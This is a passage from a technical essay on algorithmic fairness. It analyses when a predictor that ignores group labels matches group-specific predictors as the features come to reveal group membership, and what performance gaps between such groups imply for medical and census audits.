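The population-optimal prediction at x is therefore an average of the groups' links, weighted by the group posteriors. If 90% of the people with some X-ray pattern are women and 10% are men, and 20% of these women and 60% of these men are ill, the population-optimal score for the pattern is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24.

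Jones and colleagues used this decomposition to study mislabelled training data, and Jones and Glocker describe its two extremes. If the features carry no information about the group, everyone who shares them gets the same average of all the groups' links, weighted by group size. The average reduces to a single group's link when the features determine the group.

Most real cases lie between these extremes, and the decomposition also limits the error there. Subtracting the average from f_a(x) gives

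f_a(x) − E[Y|X=x] = Σ_{b≠a} [f_a(x) − f_b(x)] × P(A=b|X=x)

Each bracket is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. The weights in the sum belong to all the groups other than a, and they add up to 1 − P(A=a|X=x). Hence

|f_a(x) − E[Y|X=x]| ≤ 1 − P(A=a|X=x)

For the women in the example, whose posterior is 0.9, the population-optimal score can be off by at most 0.1. The two links differ by 0.4, so the score is off by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The error reaches the limit only if the outcome is certain in one group and impossible in all the others.

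The bound implies that, with a decision threshold of 0.5, the population-optimal and group-optimal predictors can disagree only about a person whose group-optimal score is within 1 − P(A=a|X=x) of 0.5. If P(A=a|X=x) is 0.99, they can disagree only if that score is between 0.49 and 0.51.

### What the group label is worth

The bound concerns one person at a time. To find out what the group label is worth on average, take two groups and let p be the posterior for group 1, which varies with x. The population-optimal score is pf₁ + (1 − p)f₀. It misses f₁ by (1 − p)(f₁ − f₀) and f₀ by p(f₁ − f₀). Among people with features x, a share p suffer the first error and a share 1 − p the second, so the mean squared error that the missing label causes is

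p(1 − p)²(f₁ − f₀)² + (1 − p)p²(f₁ − f₀)² = p(1 − p)(f₁ − f₀)²

Averaged over everyone, knowing the group reduces squared error by E[p(1 − p)(f₁ − f₀)²]. The factor p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the group is, and (f₁ − f₀)² measures how much the links disagree. If either factor is zero for everyone, knowing the group does not reduce the error.

Since the links never differ by more than 1, the gain cannot exceed E[p(1 − p)], which depends only on the features and the groups. This limit is 0.25 when the groups are equally large and the features reveal nothing about group membership, and 0 when the features determine the group. For equally large groups with normally distributed features, the limit is 0.23 at an AUC of 0.642, the value for predicting sex from photographs of the back of the eye. It falls to 0.087 at an AUC of 0.951, the value for race in the MIMIC chest X-rays, and to 0.045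 at an AUC of 0.986, the value for sex in the same X-rays.

An auditor can bound the gain without assuming normal distributions. At every x, p(1 − p) is no larger than the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is the best group classifier's chance of being wrong there. The average gain is therefore no larger than that classifier's error rate, and a trained classifier's error rate can't be lower, apart from chance variation. For the Hebrew recordings in *VoxKnesset*, where gender classification is 99.9% accurate, a gender label could lower the squared error of any yes-or-no prediction by at most about 0.001.

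Many developers train models on log loss instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. The average log loss of the population-optimal predictor is H(Y|X), the entropy (remaining uncertainty) of the outcome once the features are known. With the label it is H(Y|X,A). The difference is by definition the conditional mutual information I(Y;A|X), which is symmetric in Y and A:

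I(Y;A|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,A) = H(A|X) − H(A|X,Y) ≤ H(A|X)

The last step holds because entropy is never negative. The group label therefore cannot add more information about the outcome than the features leave unknown about the label. If everyone's posterior is either 0.99 or 0.01, H(A|X) is 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit when both groups are equally likely given the features.

In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) require that a measure of the value of extra information never increase when the outcome is recoded without losing anything it reveals about that information. If the outcome has three or more possible values, only mutual information, which is the reduction in expected log loss, meets this requirement, up to a constant factor. For the yes-or-no outcomes at issue here, many measures meet it, including the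 reduction in squared error.

### Why the causal process does not matter

The derivation uses only the joint distribution of features, groups and outcomes, so the bound holds whatever causal process links them. It holds even if a feature that raises the risk in one group lowers it in the other.

In the earlier label-shift example, the same finding on a scan means a risk of 0.89 in group 1 and 0.47 in group 2, but the population-optimal score is 0.77 for both. Suppose every scan also shows whether the patient has a harmless marker that 99% of group 1 and 1% of group 2 have, regardless of illness. Among people with the finding, the population-optimal score becomes 0.887 for those with the marker and 0.481 for those without it. Nearly everyone's score is now within about 0.01 of the group-optimal one, even though the predictor still doesn't receive the group label and the marker is unrelated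 to the disease within either group.

Adding the marker makes the predictor worse by some standards. Without it, a threshold of 0.5 flags 80% of the ill people in each group. With it, the same threshold flags 79% in group 1 and fewer than 1% in group 2. The group-blind predictor now approximately satisfies sufficiency but no longer satisfies separation, just as it would if it had the group label.

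Separability rules out some causal accounts. Under pure outcome shift, the features have the same distribution in both groups, so the groups cannot be separable. Under pure label shift, the total variation distance between the groups is at most the difference between their base rates. With the example's base rates of 0.5 and 0.1, this distance is at most 0.4, so for groups of equal size even the best group classifier is wrong at least 30% of the time. The example goes beyond pure label shift because of the marker. If groups are separable, something other than the frequency of the outcome must distinguish their features.

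Under covariate shift, two people from different groups with the same features have the same risk. If the groups are perfectly separable, no two people from different groups have the same features. The outcome is then independent of the group given the features only because the features already determine the group, and the relationship between features and outcome may still differ completely between the groups.

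### When separate predictors help most

The same question arises for a developer who wonders whether to build one predictor for everybody or one for each group. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, define the benefit of splitting in terms of the worse-off group:

benefit = (lowest achievable worst-group loss with one group-blind predictor) − (lowest achievable worst-group loss with a separate predictor for each group)

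They first assume that the developer knows the true distributions, as if it had unlimited data, and can use any function as a predictor. Finite data and restricted models complicate the analysis. They measure loss as the distance between the predicted and true probabilities, so ideal separate predictors have zero loss. The benefit of separate predictors then equals the loss that the best group-blind predictor cannot avoid in at least one group.

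For squared error, Wang and colleagues derive an exact expression for the benefit. In the notation above, it is the maximum of E[p(1 − p)(f₁ − f₀)²] over all relative sizes of the two groups, with each group's features and link held fixed. For log loss, it is the maximum of I(Y;A|X) over the same sizes. Their measure therefore matches the gain from knowing the group label, except that it does not give a group more weight for being larger.

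Three extreme cases show when splitting pays:

| Features | Outcome links | Benefit of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Identical | Zero |
| Same distribution in both groups | Different | Largest |
| No feature values in common | Any | Zero |

When the links are identical, the shared link is a perfect group-blind predictor. When the groups share their features but not their links, any single prediction is a compromise between the links. If loss is the absolute error, the best compromise gives the worse-off group an average loss of half the average difference between the links. Wang and colleagues construct an example in which the features that mean "yes" in one group mean "no" in the other. Separate classifiers make no mistakes in this example, but any group-blind classifier has a false positive rate or a false negative rate of at least 50% in one of the groups.

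When the groups are separable, meaning they have no feature values in common, a single predictor can match each group's relationship between features and outcome on that group's own feature values. Training a separate predictor for each group therefore offers no improvement.

For the cases in between, Wang and colleagues prove a limit in terms of the total variation distance, TV. For squared error, the benefit is at most

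√E[(f₁ − f₀)⁴ | A=a] × √(1 − TV)

for either group a. The limit goes to zero as the groups become separable, which is what the theorem needs, but it is loose. Suppose the links differ by the same amount δ everywhere. A simpler argument in the same paper, which uses the midpoint between the two links as the prediction, already shows that the benefit is at most δ²/4. The TV bound improves on that only when TV exceeds 0.9375. For normal distributions this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.996, higher than for any of the groupings of medical images that Jones and colleagues measured. With means four standard deviations apart, TV is 0.95 and the bound is 0.21δ², whereas the true benefit is 0.017δ², about a twelfth as much.

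The TV bound is loose because its proof bounds an average of products by a product of two root-mean-squares. An auditor checking whether real groups are separable enough should estimate E[p(1 − p)] directly, since the TV bound would usually be too weak to determine this.

### A worked simulation

Pfohl and colleagues test the result on simulated people with a single feature x. In their separable setting, the people are split equally between groups 0 and 1. In both groups, x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, but its mean is −2 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. The probability of the outcome is logistic(0.5x + 0.1) in group 0 and logistic(−x) in group 1, where logistic(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). As x rises, the outcome therefore becomes more likely in group 0 and less likely in group 1.

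For a person at x = −2, the centre of group 0, group 0's link gives a risk of 0.28905 and group 1's link gives 0.881, so using the wrong link would cause a large error. But the posterior probability that this person belongs to group 1 is only 0.0003. The population-optimal score, which does not use the group label, is therefore 0.28925, a difference of 0.0002 from the prediction for group 0.

Moving the mean of group 1 from 2 to 0 gives another of the paper's settings. At x = −2, the posterior for group 1 rises to 0.12 and the population-optimal score rises to 0.360. A typical member of group 0 now gets a score 7 percentage points too high, although neither link has changed.

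The next table extends the comparison to the whole population. Its figures were calculated from the simulation's parameters by numerical integration and do not appear in the paper. In the first row, both groups have the same feature distribution, an equal mixture of the normal distributions with means −2 and 0.

| Setting | Area the groups share | Ceiling, E[p(1 − p)] | Actual gain in squared error from the label |
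|---|---|---|---|
| Same features in both groups | 100% | 0.25 | 0.057 |
| Means −2 and 0 | 32% | 0.11 | 0.017 |
| Means −2 and 2 | 5% | 0.017 | 0.0007 |

The gain in the last row is only about 4% of its ceiling. The two links happen to cross near x = −0.07, almost exactly halfway between the groups, so they give nearly the same predictions for the people whose group is hardest to guess. If the links had differed by 0.5 everywhere, the gain would have been about six times as large, but still only 0.004. The simulation is therefore a rather favourable test of the claim.

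Pfohl and colleagues generated 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases for each setting and fitted gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They trained one model on x alone, one on x and the group label, and a separate model for each group. They chose the size of the trees by cross-validation on the training data.

The group-aware models had lower log loss than the group-blind ones, both overall and within groups, in every setting where the outcome depends on the group given the features, except the separable one. Adding the group label never worsened AUC. True positive rates and specificity (the share of people without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged) changed less consistently, since one often rose while the other fell. Net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives, improved in the same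 way as log loss.

Calibration showed the same pattern. Where the group label mattered, the group-blind models were miscalibrated within groups and violated sufficiency, while the group-aware models were calibrated in all settings. When the groups barely overlapped, the two kinds of model did not differ in calibration.

*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) proves that a model's excess loss over the group-optimal predictor limits how far the model can depart from calibration and sufficiency. For the population-optimal predictor under squared error, that excess is the gain in the last column of the table. Its square root is an upper limit on the typical (root-mean-square) difference between a score and the outcome rate among members of one group with that score. The limit is 0.13 for means of −2 and 0, and 0.026 for means of −2 and 2. A model with low excess loss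 therefore approximately satisfies sufficiency, even if it wasn't designed to.

In real data, the relationship between features and outcome within each group is seldom known. Pfohl and colleagues also compared group-aware and group-blind models on Californian census records, with race and ethnicity as the groups. Including the group label improved predictions of who has public health insurance for nearly every group, but it only slightly improved predictions of who earns more than $50,000 a year. A small improvement could mean that the features separate the groups, or that the groups overlap but have similar relationships between features and outcome. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring how well the features predict the group.

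### Small groups and unusual people

All these averages are over the whole population, so they can look good even when the predictor fails a small group. If group 1 is 1% of the population, E[p(1 − p)] is at most 0.0099, even if the features reveal nothing about the group. Wang and colleagues prove an equivalent bound for absolute error. When loss is averaged over everyone, the benefit of splitting is at most the smaller group's share of the population multiplied by the average difference between the links in that group.

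Suppose the outcome rate is 0.9 throughout the smaller group and 0.1 throughout the larger one, and the features separate the groups with an AUC of 0.98, as in the earlier table of posteriors. The table shows the population-optimal score for a typical member of the smaller group under the normal model.

| Smaller group's share of people | Posterior for its typical member | True risk | Population-optimal score |
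|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

In the last row, a doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 0.5 would fail to treat a typical member of the group, whose actual risk is 90%. Even so, giving the predictor everyone's group as an input would lower the overall squared error by less than 0.0064.

For two groups, dividing E[p(1 − p)] by group 1's share of the population gives the average of 1 − p among that group's members. In the last row of the table, E[p(1 − p)] is only about 0.005, but dividing it by the small group's share of 0.01 gives roughly 0.5. This is the average limit on the prediction error for a member of that group, and it is far too large to call the group separable.

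Even when the groups are the same size, the best overall predictor can be far off for some people. In the separable simulation, about 2% of each group fall on the other group's side of the midpoint. A member of group 0 at x = 2 has a true risk of 0.75, but nearly everyone else at that value belongs to group 1, so the population-optimal score is 0.12. The bound allows an error of nearly 1 for this person because the posterior for their own group is nearly 0. Such people hardly affect the averages because they are rare. With X-rays, an example would be a man whose image looks like a woman's. If the link between image and disease differs by sex, the predictor gives him the score that would be right for a woman.

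A group label would correct the score for such a person, at least in theory. Separability therefore makes the label nearly worthless on average without making it worthless to every individual. (Trained models are another matter, since adding group attributes can make their predictions worse for some groups, as Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, show.)

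### What deleting the group column achieves

People often remove the group label from the data before training to prevent discrimination. For separable groups, this barely changes the best possible predictor. Nearly everyone gets the score they would have had with the label, so any difference between the groups in error rates or acceptance rates stays almost the same. Accuracy also barely drops, so the fear of worse predictions is little reason to keep the label.

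Deleting the sensitive attribute guarantees that two people with identical features receive the same score, which can matter legally. Wang and colleagues note that treating similar people differently because of a sensitive attribute can be illegal in hiring, whereas in medicine it can be legal and ethical if it makes predictions more accurate. But the guarantee matters only when people from different groups have the same features. When the groups are separable, almost no one shares features with someone from another group, so a group-blind predictor can satisfy the guarantee while using a completely different rule for each group.

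When groups overlap, deleting the group label means that people from different groups with the same features must share a score even if their risks differ, as with the diabetes model that did not use race. Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose of the prediction. It would be a defect in a screening programme, but it might be intended where the recorded difference itself reflects unfair treatment.

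Hiding the group from a predictor requires removing the features that reveal it, which is easier for some data than for others. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) examines race-blind charging, in which prosecutors read police reports with the signs of a suspect's race removed. Californian regulations require removing names and explicit mentions of race, ethnicity and skin tone. The redaction tool in the study, bc2, also targets hairstyle, eye colour and locations. Redaction made race harder to predict, especially from reports that had contained strong clues. Readers of the redacted reports could guess race little better than they could from background information alone, which allows only a weak guess. A hospital could not redact a chest X-ray in the same way, because the clues to race seem to be spread over the whole image.

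## When trained models do not reach that match

The match between population-optimal and group-optimal predictions holds for ideal predictors. A trained model reaches it only if it is flexible enough to apply a different rule to each group, the training data contain enough people from each group, and training finds those rules.

### A model that is too simple

Suppose each patient has two yes-or-no features, w and z. The feature w is 1 for everyone in group 1 and 0 for everyone in group 2, so it identifies the group. The feature z is a test result, which is positive for half the patients in each group. In group 1, 90% of patients with a positive test and 10% of those with a negative test are ill. In group 2, these rates are reversed. The population-optimal predictor that uses only w and z correctly classifies 90% of patients in each group.

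A developer who fits a logistic regression to these data gets a score of the form

score = logistic(a + bw + cz)

The coefficient c applies to both groups, so a positive test must move every patient's score in the same direction. If the groups are equally large, the evidence from group 1 for a positive c exactly cancels the evidence from group 2 for a negative one, so the best fit sets all three coefficients to zero and gives every patient a score of 0.5. If group 1 is larger, the model applies group 1's rule to both groups. The table shows the best fit with unlimited data and a threshold of 0.5.

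| Group 1's share of patients | Score after a positive test | Accuracy in group 1 | Accuracy in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.58 | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.82 | 90% | 10% |

In the last row, the model's AUC is 0.9 in group 1 and 0.1 in group 2, where it ranks patients backwards. Its overall accuracy is 82%, so a developer who checked only that figure might be satisfied.

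Adding the group label as an input would change nothing, because w already contains it. The regression needs a product term, wz, which allows the effect of the test to differ between the groups. With that term, or with a separate regression for each group, it reproduces the ideal scores. So does a decision tree with two levels, which divides the patients by w and then by z and gives each of the four resulting sets its own score. An auditor who wants to know whether a simple model has reached the match should therefore compare it with separate models as well as with a group-aware version of itself. (In the census data of Pfohl and colleagues, a separate model helped one small group that a race input had not.)

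Developers often respond to a gap like this by giving the smaller group more weight in training. Here, weighting the groups equally would change the model's results from those in the last row of the table to those in the first. Accuracy in group 2 would rise from 10% to 50%, but only because the model had stopped using the test, and accuracy in group 1 would fall from 90% to 50%.

Wang and colleagues give a similar example with a single feature. Suppose x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of −2 in one group and 2 in the other, as in the separable simulation described earlier. Members of the lower group have the outcome if x is above −2, and members of the higher group have it if x is below 2. Any rule with one cut-off misclassifies at least half of one group, while a rule that predicts the outcome between −2 and 2 misclassifies only 0.003% of each. Wang and colleagues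 also prove that, for neural networks with one hidden layer of k units, the benefit of separate predictors is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks to zero as the groups become separable, and the second is proportional to 1/√k, so quadrupling the width of the network halves it. The bound assumes that training finds the best possible weights.

### Training that settles on another pattern

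A training procedure can fail to find the right rule even when the model class contains it. The usual algorithm for building a decision tree picks, at each step, the split that most improves predictions at that step. When the groups in the example are equally large, half the patients on each side of a split by w are ill, and the same is true of a split by z. Neither split improves predictions until the tree has made both. If the data also contain dozens of irrelevant features, one of them will probably look slightly better than w or z by chance, and the algorithm will split on it first. A tree limited to two levels then can't split by both w and z.

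Neural networks can learn a shortcut, a pattern that is easy to learn and happens to accompany the outcome in the training data. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Researchers tried resampling the data by sex and altering sex-specific regions of the images, but neither closed the gap. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that men and women had them in different proportions. Once researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes. Sex can be predicted almost perfectly from chest X-rays, so the images contained enough information for sex-specific rules, but such rules did not cause the gap.

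Alloula and colleagues then built datasets with a shortcut that worked for 95% of one group and 80% of the other, and tried four common methods of reducing bias. The results depended heavily on how they grouped the training data, and some groupings gave worse results than no correction. They conclude that a gap between two groups is not enough reason to rebalance the data by those groups.

### Excess loss as a limit on miscalibration

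The limit that excess loss places on violations of sufficiency also applies to trained models. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove that for any score f and any grouping of people,

gap ≤ 4√((L(f) − L\*)/κ)

Here L(f) is the model's expected loss, L\* is the loss of the group-optimal predictor, and κ is a constant set by the loss function (1 for squared error). The bound covers two gaps. The calibration gap is the average difference between a person's score and the outcome rate among members of their group with that score. The sufficiency gap is the average difference between that outcome rate and the rate among everyone with that score. For a single group, the bound becomes 2√((L(f) − L\*)/(κ × the group's share of the population)), so the same excess loss allows a larger gap in a smaller group.

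The square-root limit given earlier is tighter under squared error because it omits the factors of 4 and 2. The logistic regression in the last row of the table has an excess squared error of 0.0576. Group 2 is a tenth of the population, so its bound is √(0.0576/0.1), or about 0.76. The actual gap is 0.72, because patients with a score of 0.82 have a risk of 0.10.

The theorem does not assume that the features reveal the group. That condition enters through the excess loss, because the benchmark has the group label and the model may not. For squared error, the excess is a sum of three parts:

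- the loss that the model could avoid with unlimited training data
- the loss that the best model of its type could avoid by being more flexible
- the value of the group label to an ideal predictor, which for two groups is the E[p(1 − p)(f₁ − f₀)²] of the previous section

Only the last part depends on how well the features encode the group, and separability makes it small. If the model is also flexible and the data plentiful, ordinary training yields approximate sufficiency. In the logistic regression, the last part is zero and the entire excess comes from the model's lack of flexibility.

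A model with a small gap can still have a large excess loss. When the two groups in the example are equally large, the regression gives everyone a score of 0.5. This score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but its squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the ideal predictor.

The same paper proves that, for any learning algorithm, a group's gaps are in the worst case at least of the order of 1/√(pn), where n is the number of training cases and p is the group's share of them. Since pn is the number of group members in the training data, reducing the gap tenfold takes a hundred times as many of them. The proof uses groups that the features determine completely, so data from each group is still needed even when separability is perfect.

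The sufficiency gap can be much smaller on real data than in these constructions. On the UCI Adult census records, a logistic regression that predicted high income without using race or sex was only slightly less calibrated than one that used them. The confidence intervals for the groups' outcome rates overlapped in every tenth of the score range. More training data and more features reduced the sufficiency gap further, but more data did not reduce the violation of separation.

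### Calibration from minimizing loss over neural networks

To use this theorem, a developer has to believe that the model comes close to the true probabilities, which is hard to verify for a network that reads X-rays. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, prove a result that does not need this assumption. Multicalibration means calibration within many groups at once, in this case all the sufficiently large groups that a neural network with k nodes can identify. A predictor f has multicalibration error of at most γ if

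|E[c(x, f(x)) × (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ

for every function c that such a network can compute and whose values lie between −1 and 1. If c is 1 for the members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the group's average score differs from its outcome rate by at most γ divided by its share of the population.

The theorem concerns networks with n nodes whose expected squared loss is within ε of the lowest that any network of that size can achieve. For any positive α, and for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, every such network has a multicalibration error of at most √(α + ε).

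To prove this, suppose a nearly optimal network f violates the condition for some c. Adding a suitable multiple of c to f then lowers the squared loss by more than α + ε. The result is a network with only about k more nodes, and its loss is more than α below that of the best network of size n. But the lowest achievable loss is at most 1 and never rises as networks grow, so adding about k nodes can lower it by more than α at only about k/α sizes.

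Separability matters because the theorem's bound depends on how accurately a small network can identify the group. If the best such network misclassifies a share e of the population, the group's average score can differ from its outcome rate by up to (γ + e) divided by the group's share. The bound is therefore loose for a group that is only slightly separable from the rest.

Multicalibration also requires more than calibration within each demographic group. The logistic regression that scores everyone 0.5 is not multicalibrated, because a tiny network can identify the group 1 members who tested positive, and 90% of them are ill.

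The theorem's bounds are weak for small groups. To guarantee that the average score of a group with a 10% population share is within 0.05 of its outcome rate, γ must be 0.005. Even if ε is zero, α is then 0.000025, and for k = 100 the theorem allows about 4 million unlucky network sizes. A small penalty on network size avoids them, but the networks may still have to be very large.

Błasiok and colleagues caution that their result does not mean that "fairness comes for free". The result applies to networks that nearly minimize loss over the whole population, and it does not establish that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, finds such networks or how much data it would need. It also depends on networks being able to absorb corrections by growing. Logistic regression cannot do this, and its loss-minimizing score need not be calibrated even for the population as a whole.

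### Separate models with limited data

With unlimited data, separate models for each group can never do worse than a shared model of the same type. With limited data they can, because each of them learns from fewer people. Wang and colleagues bound how much the worse-off group's error falls when a developer replaces a shared classifier with separate ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the improvement lies between

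½ × disagreement − TV − 3λ − Ω  and  disagreement + Ω

Disagreement is the share of people whom the two separate classifiers would classify differently. The lower limit uses the group in which this share is larger, and the upper limit uses the other group. TV is the total variation distance between the two samples, and λ is the average training error of the separate classifiers. The last term reflects sampling error:

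Ω = 4√((2D log(6n) + 2 log(8/δ))/n)

Here n is the size of the smaller group's sample and D is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the classifiers are. It is the largest number of points they can label in every possible way, which is 11 for a linear classifier with ten features. With 10,000 people in the smaller group and 95% confidence, Ω is 0.64, which leaves almost any result possible. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 2.4 million people. Such bounds cover the worst case, and real models usually need far less data.

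For separable groups, TV is close to 1, which makes the lower limit negative, so the theorem does not guarantee that separate models help. The upper limit does not shrink as the groups become more separable, unlike the corresponding limit for ideal predictors. The outcome then depends on the type of model, as it did in the example with one or two cut-offs.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 40 datasets from OpenML, a public repository. They treated the first yes-or-no feature in each dataset as the group, and every group had between 8,000 and 10,000 members. Splitting brought little benefit when the best classifiers for the two groups were similar. It brought a large benefit in the two datasets where the classifiers differed but the groups had similar features. The datasets most relevant to separability are those in which both the classifiers and the features differed. In all of these, separate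 logistic regressions clearly outperformed a shared one. With seven-level decision trees, the benefit was small in some of these datasets, as one would expect if the more flexible shared model could learn both rules. The groups are mostly not demographic. They are also large, so the experiment is better evidence about flexibility than about small samples.

### When a group needs its own data

If the recorded outcomes are correct, how many members of a group a model needs depends on how much it can learn about them from everyone else. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe a group's expected loss with the formula

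loss ≈ σ²/m^p + τ²/n^q + δ

where m is the number of training examples from the group, n is the total number from all groups, and the other symbols are constants to be estimated. The first term covers what only the group's own data can teach, the second covers what all the data can teach, and δ is the loss that remains however much data there is. Separate models have no second term. In a linear regression where the groups share their slopes but have different intercepts, the shared data determine the slopes, and the error from estimating a group's intercept falls as 1/m.

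The formula also implies that a training set should not simply mirror the population. Suppose a group is 10% of the population, p is 1, and σ is the same for both groups. The training set that minimizes average loss over the population then draws 25% of its examples from that group, because an extra example reduces a group's loss more when the group has few examples.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets. In one, the model classified photographs by whether the subject travels by air or by land, and the groups were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). The shared term was practically zero, so pictures of vehicles did almost nothing to improve the model's performance on animals. Ten times as many pictures of animals would cut the avoidable error on animals to about a third. In the datasets of book reviews, online courses and census records, the shared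 term had the larger coefficient and fell faster as the data grew. The individual estimates are uncertain because quite different constants can fit the same curve.

Giving a group more weight in training helped most when the group was tiny, but having an adequate sample of the group helped more. Adding the group label as an input sometimes made predictions worse for a small group, probably because the model had too few examples to learn what was specific to it. Data from other groups can also make predictions worse. When Rolf and colleagues removed one source from a collection of skin images, the AUC on the remaining sources rose from 0.890 to 0.905. That source had supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign.

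A model does not always need fine-tuning data from a separable group to perform well on it. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell odd from even handwritten digits, some red and some green. Colour separates the images perfectly, yet the network classified green digits well after fine-tuning on red ones alone. Fine-tuning on low digits alone made it much worse at high digits, because learning that a 3 is odd does not help it recognise a 7 as odd. As with colour, age is easy to predict from the MIMIC chest X-rays, but a model detected fluid around the lungs in older patients equally accurately whether its fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none.

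Alloula and colleagues argue that how much a group's accuracy depends on its share of the data is related to how far apart the groups are in the model's internal representation, among people with the same outcome. They prove that if this distance, measured as total variation, is at most ε, changing the mix of groups in the data used to retrain the final layer changes a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. Their experiments suggest that groups that are far apart usually need their own data, though the theorem does not show that they must. Across chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, groups that were further apart depended more on their share of the data. A group's share of the original training data, its initial performance and the frequency of its outcomes did not consistently predict this dependence.

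In most of these experiments the base model had already seen every group before fine-tuning, which probably made the effects smaller. Alloula and colleagues found the same pattern with larger effects when they trained models from scratch. They also fine-tuned two large radiology models, each already trained on more than a million images. Balancing the fine-tuning data by imaging procedure or X-ray angle raised average accuracy within groups by two or three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race made little difference.

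## What a performance gap between separable groups can and cannot show

Suppose an auditor finds that a chest X-ray model performs worse on women than on men. The X-rays reveal each patient's sex, so a good model can apply a different rule to each sex, and the gap presumably doesn't come from having to use one rule for both. This reasoning holds under certain conditions, but it is hard to check because the usual methods for explaining a gap compare similar people from different groups, and separable groups have few similar people to compare.

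### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises:

1. The groups are separable on the model's features.
2. The model's scores are close to the population-optimal scores for those features.
3. The recorded outcomes are correct, and the test sample represents the people on whom the model will be used.

The first premise implies that the population-optimal score is close to the group-optimal score for nearly everyone. Together with the second, it implies that the model's scores are also close to group-optimal. The third implies that the audit measures the performance the model will have in use. Failure to account for group membership therefore does not explain the gap, and neither a group label nor a separate model trained on the same features would noticeably improve predictions for the worse-served group.

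The remaining explanation is that the outcome is harder to predict from these features in one group than in the other. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this difference in task difficulty from a model's failure to perform as well as it could. It cites a chest X-ray study by Larrazabal and colleagues, in which models trained only on women still performed worse on women than on men for some diseases, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). No disease clearly showed the opposite pattern. A likely reason is that breast tissue hides part of the chest in a frontal X-ray.

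### How the premises can fail

Even when groups are highly separable, ignoring the group label could explain some performance gaps. For the MIMIC chest X-rays, knowing a patient's race could reduce squared error by at most 0.087. If squared error is 0.05 higher in one racial group than in the other, ignoring race could in principle account for the whole difference. An auditor can rule out this explanation only for gaps well above the limit. For a small group, the auditor needs a limit calculated from that group's own members.

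The second premise is often the weakest. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides a performance gap into differences in bias (error from a model too rigid to fit the group), variance (error from limited training data) and noise (error that even the best predictor would make). The premise requires bias and variance to be small in both groups. On the UCI Adult census records, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, which means much of the original gap was not noise.

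In the study by Larrazabal and colleagues, the networks were flexible and the images revealed each patient's sex, so the first premise held. But Petersen and colleagues point out that the models did significantly worse on an underrepresented sex than models trained only on that sex, so the other premise failed.

If a separate model for the worse-served group does better than the shared model, it reveals such a failure. If it does not, the failure can't be ruled out, because the separate model was trained on fewer people. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that separate classifiers raised error rates for both groups because each had less training data.

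The third premise fails if the recorded outcomes are wrong for one group, or if whether people are included in the data depends on their outcomes. Pfohl and colleagues simulate a dataset that includes 80% of the people without the outcome, but only 50% of those with it in one group and 25% in the other. A true risk of 0.5 then looks like 0.38 in the first group and 0.24 in the second. A model trained on these data would learn the false risks, and they would look correct in an audit on data collected the same way. Selection that depends only on the features or the group does less harm because the group-optimal predictor stays correct, although its average performance can change.

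### Irreducible only for the chosen features

Even when all three premises hold, the conclusion applies only to the features in use. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, a model can have equal expected error in both only if it uses additional information or has more bias or variance than the best predictor. Using additional information deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it can narrow the gap without making anyone's predictions worse.

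In the earlier 90%/60% example, the existing features give each patient in group 2 a risk of either 0.4 or 0.6. Suppose a new blood test shows that each of these patients really has a risk of either 0.1 or 0.9. The higher risk applies to 37.5% of the patients previously assigned 0.4 and 62.5% of those assigned 0.6. With the test result, a model can classify 90% of group 2 correctly, and the gap disappears.

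Chen and colleagues look for the types of people among whom the groups' error rates differ most, to find out where new measurements might help. In the Adult records, the model missed 41% of high-earning women in executive or managerial jobs and 16% of high-earning men in those jobs. In other occupations the figures were 54% and 46%. A more detailed description of managerial jobs might therefore reduce the gap. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. Error rates across five ethnic groups ranged from 12% to 30% among cancer patients and from 5% to 20% among cardiac patients.

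Petersen and colleagues give medical reasons for such differences. For example, abdominal ultrasound produces poorer images of obese patients, and fluctuating hormone levels can make some diagnoses harder in women unless doctors measure the hormones. They conclude that underperforming groups may need better data as well as more data.

Auditors cannot easily establish how much of a gap is noise. Without assumptions about the data, no estimate of noise is guaranteed to converge to the truth at any particular rate. Chen and colleagues tried three methods on the Adult records, and all three suggested more noise for men than for women. But one method put the error of the best possible classifier for men between 10% and 19%, while another put it at no more than 4%. An auditor can therefore have good reason to think one group is harder to predict without knowing how much of the gap is unavoidable.

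### Whether such a gap is unfair

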